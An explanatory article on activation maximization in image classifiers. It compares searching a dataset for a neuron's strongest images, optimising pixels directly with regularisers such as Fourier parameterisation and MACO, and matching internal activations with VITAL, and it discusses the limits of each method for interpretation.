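# Finding the Images That Most Activate a Neuron: Dataset Search, Generative Optimisation and Text Prompts

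## What it means to find a neuron's preferred input

A neural network that classifies photographs contains thousands of small computing units called neurons. During training, each neuron comes to respond to some image patterns and not others, without anyone specifying which. One way to find out is to look for the image that makes a chosen neuron respond most strongly. Researchers can search a collection of photographs, adjust an image step by step until the response stops growing, or have a text-to-image model generate one from a written description. An image made for this purpose, rather than found, is called a prototype of the neuron.

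*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the idea of a neuron's preferred input to the 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat different images on a screen and recorded from its visual cortex. One cell fired strongly for a bar of light at a particular position and orientation. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. Researchers later used the same technique to find human neurons that respond to particular celebrities, such as the actress Halle Berry. These experiments can reveal a preference only for something the researchers show. With an artificial network, researchers can try millions of images and can also calculate how changing any pixel would alter the neuron's response.

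### From a map of responses to one number

A colour image enters a network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. In a convolutional network, a layer slides a small grid of weights (a filter) across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position, producing a map with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A layer has many filters, and each produces its own map, or channel. Slides for *CS 4803 / 7643*, a deep learning course at Georgia Tech, give the example of a layer with 128 channels of 13 by 13 positions, where channel 17 is studied by running many images through the network and recording that channel's values. "Neuron" most often means a whole channel. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, count about seven thousand of them in GoogLeNet, an older image classifier still used as a test case.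 Vision transformers have no such maps. They cut the image into patches and carry a vector for each patch, so Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, treat one coordinate of those vectors, across all patches, as the counterpart of a channel.

Channel 17 gives 169 values for a single image, but ranking images requires one number per image. This number is the neuron's activation, written a(x) for an image x. It is usually the mean over all positions, the maximum, or the value at one fixed position such as the centre, and the choice can change which image ranks highest. Suppose a photograph has a small dog in one corner, and the channel's value is 20 at that spot and 0 everywhere else. A close-up of a carpet gives 2 at every position. The dog photograph ranks higher by the maximum (20 to 2), but the carpet ranks higher by the mean (2 to about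 0.12) and by the value at the centre (2 to 0).

The method of summarising a feature map as a single number has to suit the feature. According to *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022), the maximum measures peak strength, while the mean measures how much of the feature the image contains. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) recommends the mean for low-level patterns, which spread over the whole map, and the maximum for objects, which usually occur in one place.

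The mean has another defect when a map still contains negative values. Reinbold and Westermann (2020), in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, use the example of a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector whose weights sum to zero. Summing the filter's output over an entire image multiplies every pixel by every weight once, borders aside. The total is therefore the sum of the weights times the sum of the pixels, which is zero, so an image full of edges scores the same as a blank one. Reading only the centre position avoids this, but the preferred image then depends on the neuron's receptive field (the part of the image that can influence that position), which makes neurons from different layers hard to compare. Reinbold and Westermann instead take the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood and average those.

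Measuring after the layer's nonlinearity, a simple function that the network applies to each weighted sum, avoids much of this problem. The most common nonlinearity, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so positive and negative responses no longer cancel, and Reinbold and Westermann accept that a plain mean may then be enough. But the ReLU also makes it harder to improve an image gradually. Wherever the weighted sum is negative, the output is a constant zero, so it can't be used to tell which change would help.

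In a classifier's last layer, where each neuron stands for a class, the values before and after the softmax function are very different quantities. The value before is the neuron's logit. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If there are two classes, each with a logit of 5, the target class has a probability of 0.5. Lowering the other logit to 0 raises that probability to 0.993, though the target's logit is still 5. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, warns that suppressing the alternatives is often the easiest way to raise a probability, and reports better-looking images from logits. Zhu and Cangelosi maximise logits for the same reason. Probabilities are still useful for finding what is distinctive about one neuron, because they take account of the others. Nguyen and colleagues point out that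 an image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" will probably excite "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike.

### The search problem

Once a(x) has a definition, the task fits on one line:

x∗ = argmax a(x), for x in X

A neuron's preferred input is the image that activates it most, out of all the images in an allowed set X. This formulation comes from *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), who named the technique activation maximization. They measured activation before the nonlinearity, as the neuron's summed input plus a constant bias. The simple method, they wrote, is to pick the training or test images with the highest activation, but this restricts the search needlessly, since the best input may well be an image that nobody collected.

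Their version carried one condition, that x must have a fixed overall size, or norm, ρ. A neuron in the first layer shows why. Its activation is w·x + b, where w is its list of weights and b its bias, so once an image gives a positive w·x, multiplying that image by ten multiplies this term by ten, and there is no maximum to find. With the size fixed, the best input is the one proportional to the weights, x∗ = ρw/‖w‖, which is a picture of the filter itself. (Ordinary images have a limit of their own, since no pixel can go beyond full brightness.)

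Deeper neurons have no such formula, and Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent. A trained network is a differentiable function, so a computer can work out, for every pixel, how much a slight increase would raise or lower the activation. This list of slopes is the gradient. The procedure starts from random pixels, moves each one a little in the direction that helps, recomputes the slopes and repeats:

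x ← x + ε · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here ε is a small step size. The process works much like training a network, except that the image changes and the weights stay fixed. It stops at a local maximum, where no small change to the image increases the neuron's activation, but a very different image may activate the neuron more strongly.

Erhan and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running the procedure from nine random starts per neuron, on small networks trained on handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) or natural image patches (12 by 12). Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. They found this surprising and suggested that showing the one dominant pattern characterises a neuron well. That conclusion does not carry over to large classifiers, where many neurons respond to several distinct kinds of image.

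### Which images the search may reach

The result depends as much on the choice of X as on the neuron. The smallest set in common use is a dataset such as ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Because the dataset is finite, a computer can run every image through the network and identify exactly which one activates the neuron most. That image's activation is the dataset maximum.

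At the other extreme, X contains every possible array of pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size GoogLeNet takes, has 150,528 values. Each value can take 256 levels, so the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. Almost none of these images show anything recognisable, and unrestricted gradient ascent tends to produce noise that activates the neuron strongly but that people can't interpret.

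A generator, a network that turns a list of numbers called the latent code into an image, gives a set in between. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator that takes a code of 4,096 numbers and was trained to make its output look as much like ImageNet photographs as possible. They compare it to a painter who can paint many kinds of picture from a description. If h is the code and G(h) is the picture, the goal is now to find the h that maximises a(G(h)). Gradient ascent works as before, except that each step changes the code, which makes the pixels change together.

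A diffusion model also generates images, but in many steps. It is trained to estimate the random noise that has been added to photographs. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes part of the estimated noise at each step. Many diffusion models also accept text. A separate network, the text encoder, converts a prompt into vectors, which the diffusion model uses at every step to make the image fit the prompt. *DEXTER* (2025) uses such a model to find images that activate a neuron. It converts a prompt into a vector with the text encoder of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Stable Diffusion, with its weights fixed, generates an image from the vector, and the network under study processes the image to produce the neuron's activation.

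The last kind of set contains the images that a model can generate from a text prompt, and its limits are the hardest to define. The same prompt produces a different image each time the initial noise changes, and the set leaves out anything that the prompt doesn't specify or the model fails to generate.

Every photograph and every generated picture is an array of pixels, so the true maximum over all pixel arrays is at least as high as the maximum over any of the other sets. Between a dataset and a generator, either maximum could be higher, because the generator may be unable to reproduce the best photograph but can also make pictures that are not in the dataset. Whether a generated image activates a neuron more strongly than the best dataset image therefore has to be measured for each neuron.

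Restricting the set of images also makes the results harder to interpret. *Feature Visualization* arranges the options on a spectrum from free pixels to dataset images. Images nearer the dataset end are more realistic, but they are also more likely to contain things that merely accompany what the neuron detects. With a generator, it is also hard to tell what came from the neuron and what came from the generator's training.

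### Percentiles and ratios

An activation of 7.3 is hard to interpret by itself because neurons differ in their range. Researchers therefore compare it with the same neuron's responses to natural images. One measure is the activation percentile, which is the percentage of natural images that activate the neuron less. Another is to divide the activation by the neuron's maximum over the dataset. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) does this for images within a dataset and calls the result relative activation. For a generated image, the result is called the activation ratio. Unlike a percentile, which stops at 100, this ratio can go above 1 and so measures how far the image exceeds the dataset maximum.

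An image can reach a high percentile for a neuron even if thousands of other images activate that neuron more strongly. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, studied neurons in macaque visual areas V1 and V4 using "digital twins", networks that predict each recorded neuron's responses. For each neuron, they had a language model summarise captions of the 15 most activating of 1.2 million ImageNet images, generated new images from the summary, and then rotated, scaled and shifted these for the best fit. The best resulting image exceeded the 95th percentile for 96.1% of the V4 neurons and the 99th for 84.4%. Random images adjusted in the same way exceeded the 95th for 8.8% and the 99th for none, so the descriptions clearly carried information about the neurons. But 1% of 1.2 million is 12,000, so nearly 12,000 ImageNet images may still activate a neuron more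 strongly than an image just above the 99th percentile. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that reaching a high percentile is a weaker test than equalling the top 15.

Both measures also depend on the images being compared. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) matched real photographs with Stable Diffusion images and compared their effect on neurons in the classifier InceptionV3. Even when the generated image followed the structure of the real one, the real image produced the stronger activation in 68.1% of pairs. A dataset of synthetic images would probably give a lower baseline than a dataset of photographs.

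### What researchers use prototypes for

Most prototypes are used to name what a neuron detects. A more practical use is to catch a network relying on a spurious cue, something that tends to accompany an object in the training photographs without being part of it. Nguyen and colleagues note that if a neuron responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone doesn't show whether the neuron is responding to the bird or the branch. An optimised image can help settle this, because the search favours adding a branch only if the branch increases the activation. The main argument for optimisation in *Feature Visualization* is that it separates the causes of a response from things that merely correlate with them.

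The inference is sometimes less certain. Images optimised for the "bell pepper" neuron of one classifier often show several scattered pieces of pepper instead of a whole one. Nguyen and colleagues raise the possibility that the network learned only shiny green skin and never the shape of a pepper. But they add that changing pixels one by one makes it easy to add local details and hard to compose a coherent object, so the scattered pieces may come from the method.

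The technique has also returned to neuroscience, as a way to check models of the brain. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used a network that predicts brain-scan responses. They optimised still images to maximise the mean predicted response of a whole region minus the mean elsewhere in the cortex. They used no generator, so any face in the result would have to come from the model under study. The images for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, showed small oriented edges, and those for the fusiform face area showed eyes, noses and jaw outlines, which matches decades of experimental findings. The face-area image raised the predicted response to 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. However, this comparison used a single portrait, and a search through many photographs might have found one with a much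 stronger response.

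## Searching a dataset for the strongest images

A dataset search usually returns a list of the images that most activate a neuron, not only the strongest one. The computer records every neuron's activation as each image goes through the network, so one pass over the dataset is enough for all the neurons. For each neuron, it keeps a list of the k strongest images so far and replaces the weakest when a new image produces a higher activation. A researcher then looks through the list for something the images share.

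### From a ranking to a set of pictures

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a typical method. It averages a neuron's activation over all patches of each of 50,000 images, arranges the 20 images with the highest averages in a grid, and adds heatmaps that are bright where the neuron fired. It then asks a vision-language model whether one visual feature explains all 20 images.

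Many researchers crop the images rather than show them whole. A neuron in an early convolutional layer responds to only a small part of the image, so everything outside the receptive field of its most active position is a distraction. Vision transformers have no fixed receptive field, but the problem is similar. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features in early layers often fire on a few patches, sometimes just one. The whole image is then uninformative, so the paper shows the patches that activate the feature most strongly.

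A search can also rank positions from the start. *DUNE* (2026) treats every pair of an image and a position as a separate entry and takes the top k. Two parts of one photograph can then both appear, which helps if the neuron responds to them for different reasons, but a photograph with a repeated texture can take up several of the k places.

Every neuron has 20 images that activate it most, even if it has no clear preference. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) therefore divides each high activation by the neuron's median activation over the dataset. A low ratio suggests that the neuron barely distinguishes its strongest images from ordinary ones. The paper uses a threshold of 10 for the classifier ResNet-50, though thresholds from 4 to 12 gave nearly the same results.

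The main strength of dataset search is that it returns only real photographs, whereas an optimiser can find meaningless patterns that happen to excite a neuron. The photographs can also correct a wrong guess about what the neuron detects. In one case from *Feature Visualization*, an optimised image looked like the top of a dog's head, but more varied optimised images suggested fur texture. The dataset images supported the fur interpretation, and they included a spoon with a texture and colour close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron.

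### How the maximum depends on the number of images

Adding images to a dataset can raise a neuron's dataset maximum but never lower it. A simple model gives an idea of how much. Suppose that the share of images with an activation above t falls exponentially, with a scale s that differs from neuron to neuron:

P(a > t) = e^(−t/s)

Among N images, the expected number above t is N·e^(−t/s). This equals one when t = s ln N, so the strongest image should lie somewhere near that value. The exact average is slightly higher:

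E[max] ≈ s(ln N + 0.58)

The expected maximum is about 11.4s for ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images and 14.6s for its training set of about 1.28 million, a difference of about 3.2s. Each doubling of the dataset adds about 0.7s. For these differences to hold, only the upper tail has to be exponential, but the images also have to be independent draws from the same source, so near-duplicates reduce the effective size of a dataset.

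How much a larger dataset raises a neuron's maximum activation depends on the tail of its activation distribution, which may differ between neurons. If the activation has a ceiling and many images come close to it, a larger dataset adds almost nothing. With a Gaussian tail, going from 50,000 to 1.28 million images raises the typical maximum by only about 0.7 standard deviations. With a heavy tail, where the share of images with activations above t falls as 1/t⁴, the same increase more than doubles the typical maximum. Researchers can check which case applies by computing the maximum on random subsets of increasing size.

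The size of the dataset matters most when other activations are compared with the dataset maximum. Under the exponential model, a prototype with an activation of 13s has an activation ratio of about 1.14 against the expected maximum of the validation set and 0.89 against that of the training set. The same image would count as stronger than the best photograph in a paper that used the validation set but weaker in one that used the training set, so an activation ratio means little unless the paper states the dataset.

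Small datasets can also miss a pattern entirely. If a pattern occurs in one photograph out of 100,000, a random sample of 50,000 has a 61% chance of containing no examples. With 1.28 million photographs, that chance is practically zero. But more photographs help only if they come from a source where the pattern occurs. Adding holiday pictures to a dataset, for example, would add few images of microscope slides.

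The network's own training images are an obvious place to search because the neuron learned its response from them, but outsiders often can't get them. OpenAI, for example, never released the 400 million image–text pairs it used to train CLIP. Without the training images, researchers have to search a public dataset, and their choice of dataset can change the results.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

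A neuron's strongest examples can change with the dataset searched, even when the network stays the same. The best-known demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which studied a language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers. The paper treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that gave it the highest value. For neuron 221, the strongest of 164,246 questions from Quora were about the meaning of particular songs. In 58,645 entries drawn from Wikipedia, the strongest described events and began with a date. In a sample of 198,085 sentences from novels, the strongest described characters pulling a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

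To find out whether this was typical, the researchers used four collections totalling 624,712 sentences. Two annotators judged each list of ten sentences without knowing whether it held a neuron's strongest sentences or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 lists for neurons but in only 4 of the 29 random lists, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But the same neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

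Arbitrary directions in the 768-dimensional space, which correspond to no single neuron, did as well as neurons, and 27 of their 33 lists had a pattern. If almost any direction produces a coherent top ten, coherence is poor evidence for the usual conclusion that a particular neuron is dedicated to the theme.

The explanation is partly geometric. BERT places the four collections in separate regions of its space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different region in each collection. Sentences on similar topics also lie close together, so those near the top-ranked sentence tend to rank highly too, and the list has a common topic even if the neuron doesn't encode it. The annotators also contributed, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

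Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some meanings that held across all four datasets. They took 915 common words and checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% did in all four, which is still far above chance. They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets, and they left images to future work. The geometric explanation could well apply to images, because vision networks also place similar images close together.

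*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), a later study of language models, found instability even between two similar collections of general web text, the Pile and C4. It studied sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. In each experiment, one language model described about 250 features from activating examples, and another scored the descriptions on further text. On one of the four scoring methods, the ten best-scoring features from the two collections overlapped less than chance would predict. The descriptions stayed similar, unlike the themes in BERT, so this result is mainly a warning about the scores. Each collection was also small, at 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, so sampling noise could be substantial.

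### Properties that occur together

Even with a large, well-chosen dataset, we may not be able to tell whether a neuron responds to a bird or to its branch, or which of the bird's properties it responds to. If every spotted bird in a collection is also brown, a neuron that detects spots and a neuron that detects brown plumage could rank the photographs in the same order. We could tell them apart only with a spotted bird of another colour or a brown bird without spots. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, mention such confounders as a drawback of interpreting features through dataset examples, and synthesise images instead.

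Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that respond to similar images but track different properties. The features came from vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into vectors. In one pair, both features fired on nearly the same images, in nearly the same places, but one tracked whether a pattern was present and the other tracked how dense it was. The researchers told the two apart by strengthening or weakening each feature inside the network and turning the altered vectors back into pictures.

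They then measured how much different kinds of evidence help. From each dataset's candidates they took 1,000 features, and for each one they chose five pairs of unseen photographs that were similar overall but differed sharply in how much they activated the feature. GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from OpenAI, had to guess which photograph activated the feature more, so guessing at random would score 50%. These are the percentages of correct answers for features of the encoder DINOv3:

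| Evidence shown to the model | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Strongest images and altered reconstructions | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Strongest and weakly activating images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The strongest images were least informative on the bird and car datasets, where the categories differ in small details. Adding weakly activating images helped most. Any dataset search has already scored these images, so researchers who look only at the strongest ones ignore useful evidence they already have. Reconstructions raised accuracy by one or two points on birds and cars but lowered it on ImageNet.

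### What lies below the top of the list

A neuron also affects the network when its activation is well below its maximum. To measure how much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest images, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set one ResNet-50 neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each ImageNet validation image. On average, the top 15 images accounted for 0.258% of a neuron's total effect, the top 100 for 1.522%, and the top 5,000, a tenth of the dataset, for 31.42%.

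The fifteen strongest images make up 0.03% of the dataset but account for a quarter of one percent of the total effect, so each has between eight and nine times the average effect. The total may also exaggerate the importance of weak activations, because Oikarinen and Weng added up the sizes of the changes whether they helped or harmed the network, so thousands of small, random disturbances would accumulate instead of cancelling out. Even so, a description that covers only these fifteen images is probably inadequate.

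A neuron's strongest images can give an incomplete picture because weaker activations sometimes come from different things. One ResNet-50 neuron that Oikarinen and Weng examined responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a list of its strongest images would miss the animals. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a milder case, using generated images. At low activations of one feature, the images showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court. At high activations, they consistently contained a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. The paper concludes that looking only at extreme activations can overstate one part of what a feature responds to.

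The easiest remedy is to take examples from further down the list. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) labels features from the ten strongest examples instead of one, because the single strongest may not be typical. MaxAct*, a method for language models that *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses as a baseline, stores the 1,000 strongest activations and picks 15 of them uniformly at random. This gives more variety, but all 15 examples still come from the upper end of the activation range.

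Another approach is to divide a neuron's whole activation range and explain each part. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, did this for 512 neurons of a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes. They split each neuron's activations into five ranges and, for each range, looked for the combination of up to three concepts, such as "(cat OR dog) AND brown", that best matched the places where the activation fell within it. The score is the area shared by the concepts and the activations, divided by the total area covered by either, so a perfect match scores 1. The average fell from 0.212 in the lowest range to 0.079 in the highest, so even the strongest activations fitted their explanations poorly. The higher scores for weak activations don't mean that they are easier to understand, since they probably cover larger areas, which makes overlap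 easier.

A description can also be tested against a neuron's full range of activations. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this by calculating the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across the 50,000 validation images. Paying people to label all of those images would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron. Labelling a small random sample is cheaper, but most concepts are rare, so 90 random images might well include no example.

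Importance sampling reduces the number of images that need labels. Another model, SigLIP, first estimates how likely each image is to contain the concept. The method then favours images where both this estimate and the activation are far from their averages, since these affect the correlation most. Each image is weighted to correct for how likely it was to be chosen, because the sample is unrepresentative. The method needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling for similar accuracy. Together with a better way of combining raters' answers, it reduced the cost to $0.72 per description.

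With this test, Oikarinen and colleagues compared five automatic description methods on 100 neurons from each of two vision models, using 90 images per neuron. Linear Explanations, the only method fitted to the whole range of activations, had the highest average correlation, at 0.195. The others scored between 0.120 and 0.160. Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to create its descriptions, which might have given it an advantage, but it still came first when the researchers combined the raters' answers without SigLIP's estimates.

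All of these correlations are low. At a correlation of 0.195, even the best short description explains less than 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Oikarinen and colleagues expect the strongest images to be a better guide to SAE features than to ordinary neurons, because SAE features tend to respond to fewer unrelated things.

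## Optimising pixels directly

A dataset search can only return images that someone has collected. Gradient ascent on pixels, which Erhan and colleagues used, can create new ones. At each step, the computer works backwards through the layers from the neuron to calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect its activation, then changes the pixels to increase it. A run takes hundreds or thousands of steps. The activation rises, but the image usually ends up looking like coloured static.

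### Why the search ends in noise

Optimising pixels directly can produce noise partly because tiny changes add up. Suppose that changing any one of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image by 0.01 changes the activation by only 0.001. If every value changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation, the activation rises by about 150. Neighbouring pixels often change in opposite directions, so the result is fine-grained noise. An image that activates the neuron strongly through patterns that mean nothing to a person is called an adversarial maximum.

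The network's structure also adds regular patterns. Many networks shrink their maps with strided convolutions, where the filter moves two positions at a time. A filter three pixels wide then covers pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on, so most odd-numbered pixels fall within two windows and even-numbered ones within one. In two dimensions, a pixel can fall within one, two or four windows, and pixels in more windows tend to get larger gradients. *Feature Visualization* shows the checkerboards this produces and describes them as an important cause of the noise, though it says the noise is not fully understood. According to *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), the checkerboards are worse for deeper neurons because the gradient passes through more layers that each add one.

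Tuning the step size doesn't remove the noise. After a long run, some of what the neuron really detects tends to appear, but the high-frequency patterns still dominate.

### Penalties, transformations and Fourier space

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, known as total variation:

maximise a(x) − λ·TV(x), where TV(x) = Σ |difference between neighbouring pixels|

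In a 224-by-224 greyscale image, a single sharp vertical edge from black (0) to white (1) has a total variation of 224. A checkerboard whose neighbouring pixels differ by just 0.01 has a total variation of 999, because it contains 99,904 pairs of neighbours. The penalty therefore discourages even faint noise. But black and white stripes eight pixels wide have a total variation of 6,048, so the penalty also discourages the patterns that activate a neuron that detects stripes or fur. Blurring the image at every step has the same drawback, though a bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving strong edges, reduces it. *SALVE* (2025) still uses total variation, combined with a penalty on large pixel values, to visualise SAE features.

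Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that it must activate the neuron in many slightly different versions. This works against any pattern that needs an exact position, size or angle. For example, noise that depends on exact alignment with the network's grid may lose its effect after a shift of one pixel. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and scaling of up to 5%, and found even small transformations very effective. Small ranges do little harm, but if the image could rotate by any angle, an upright face would score no better than an upside-down one.

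The third remedy changes how the computer stores the image. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from gradual changes across the whole picture to alternation between adjacent pixels. In photographs, a wave's strength falls roughly in proportion to its frequency. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimises a list of wave coefficients z, each multiplied by a weight w that is smaller for higher frequencies:

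x = F⁻¹(w · z)

Here F⁻¹ converts waves back into pixels. In plain gradient ascent, each step changes a wave in proportion to w². If w is 1/f, a wave with 100 cycles across the image changes 10,000 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle, given the same slope. With Adam, the optimiser that *Feature Visualization* used, the ratio is closer to 100 because Adam evens out the step sizes. The method also separates the colour channels, which rise and fall together in photographs.

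Unlike a penalty, this change rules out no images, since every image still has a set of coefficients, but it makes noise slower to form. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether it only speeds up the search or leads to a different local maximum. Combining it with random transformations gave the best images and became the standard method. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses an implementation of this method to visualise concept vectors, which are directions in a layer's activation space, and reports images consistent with the most strongly activating dataset examples.

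### Fixing the strength of every wave

The Fourier method works less well on newer, deeper networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) used it to make an image for every class of a vision transformer, and found that these images had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. Older networks such as VGG did not show this excess. The paper's explanation is that slowing the growth of high frequencies cannot hold them back indefinitely if the gradient keeps pushing towards them.

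Their method, MACO, makes the excess impossible. Each wave has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a set of photographs and optimises only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

People recognise objects mainly from phase, so the search can still form shapes when it optimises only the phase. This also halves the number of values to optimise and needs no penalty weight. The only random transformations left are added noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average.

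Fel and colleagues made 500 class images for each of three networks and showed them to six other classifiers. In every pairing, the classifier recognised more of the MACO images (48% to 97%) than of the Fourier images (20% to 64%). In another experiment, each of 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and had to choose the one that activated a class neuron more. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 to 1.9 times higher with MACO images than with Fourier images. Participants who saw Fourier images did not do significantly better than those who saw none.

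The more natural images also activated the neuron less. When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's transparency mask, which hides unimportant areas, and then the crops and the noise, the average logit rose from 5.12 to 11.7, but the images became less similar to real photographs of the class. A prototype is therefore readable partly because the search stops short of the highest activation it could reach.

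The fixed magnitudes also exclude some legitimate images. A regular pattern of stripes concentrates its energy in a few waves, so MACO can't produce an image of stripes alone. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from the spectrum of natural photographs.

### Checking the activations inside the network

An image can have natural frequencies and still affect the network unnaturally. In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) responded to evidence that networks process optimised images differently from photographs. Their method optimises pixels directly, but only for class logits, not for neurons inside the network. It first adjusts random pixels until the network assigns all classes roughly equal probability. It then raises the chosen class's logit, applying random transformations to the image at each step and penalising differences between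 neighbouring pixels.

The transformations were chosen by testing 125 combinations on the goldfish class of the classifier ResNet-18. The chosen combination made the activations in all layers most similar to the average for 100 goldfish photographs. It allowed rotations of up to 180 degrees and shifts of up to half the image, far more than *Feature Visualization* used.

For 11 other classes, the average rank correlation between a prototype's activations and the class average was 0.54. It was 0.50 for individual photographs of the same class and 0.41 for photographs of other classes. On InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, the figures were 0.56, 0.50 and 0.40. The prototypes clearly passed this test, but an image can pass without resembling a real photograph. Each photograph's background, lighting and pose move its activations away from the class average, so an unrealistic image can be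 closer to that average than any photograph is.

A prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, so Tagade and Rumbelow predicted that ResNet-18 would be less accurate for darker-skinned people in gowns. They collected about 50 pictures of each group and found an accuracy of 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people. The gap fits the prediction, but could be due to chance with so few pictures. They also predicted that a face would make the network mistake a mortarboard for a gown. Accuracy on mortarboards was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one.

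### Matching the activations of real images

Tagade and Rumbelow used internal activations to choose their settings and check the result. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes them the target of the search, looking for an image whose activations are distributed like those of real reference images. Maximising a neuron's mean activation instead favours images that repeat a feature, since ten dog faces usually score higher than one.

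For a class neuron, the references are 50 random training images of that class. For an inner neuron, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph. For each channel in several layers, the computer sorts each reference's values by size and averages the values at each rank across the references. It then sorts the generated image's values for the same channel and moves each towards the average at the same rank.

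Suppose a channel has four positions. The generated image gives 8, 1, 9 and 7, and the sorted reference values are 0, 1, 2 and 9. Matched by rank, the 9 stays the same, but the targets for the 8, 7 and 1 are 2, 1 and 0. This channel normally responds strongly at one position, not three, so repeating the pattern increases the loss. The loss is the mean squared difference between the values and their targets, plus small penalties on total variation and pixel size.

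The reference patches for an inner neuron often share a background. For example, a neuron that detects animal ears may have reference patches full of grass, and matching all their activations would add grass to the image. VITAL therefore weights each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the target neuron's response. It usually omits these weights for class neurons, because they can remove parts of the object. When the weights were used for a mushroom class, the image showed the cap but not the stem.

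Görgün and colleagues tested five ImageNet classifiers, three convolutional networks and two vision transformers, with three images per class. They asked CLIP to name the class of each image, and these are the percentages it got right:

| Network | VITAL | MACO | Fourier | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 66.6 | 12.9 | 6.7 | 69.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 63.5 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 65.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 58.7 | 9.3 | 4.9 | 70.6 |
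| ViT-L-16 | 68.2 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 56.0 | 17.5 | 10.3 | 65.8 |

DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses statistics of real images, reached 29.9% on ResNet50 and 10.0% on DenseNet121. VITAL's lead is large, but ResNet50 recognised only 29.4% of the MACO images made from it, whereas in tests by MACO's developers, Fel and colleagues, other classifiers recognised at least 82% of the images made from a related network. The two sets of tests used different image sizes and network versions, so the results probably depend heavily on such settings.

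The classifiers recognised between 89.6% and nearly 100% of their VITAL images. This is weaker evidence than CLIP's results. ResNet50's last layer computes class scores from the average of each channel, and an image that matches the distribution of a channel's values also matches its average, so high accuracy follows almost automatically. Good scores are also almost automatic on measures of realism that compare network features of generated and real images, because VITAL optimises something very similar.

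The supplement to *VITAL* compares prototypes for 90 inner neurons of ResNet50 with the 50 ImageNet images that activate each neuron most. A VITAL prototype would activate its neuron more strongly than a randomly chosen one of those 50 images about 56% of the time, compared with 31% for Fourier and 26% for MACO. Fourier and MACO both try to maximise the activation, while VITAL doesn't.

#### The human studies

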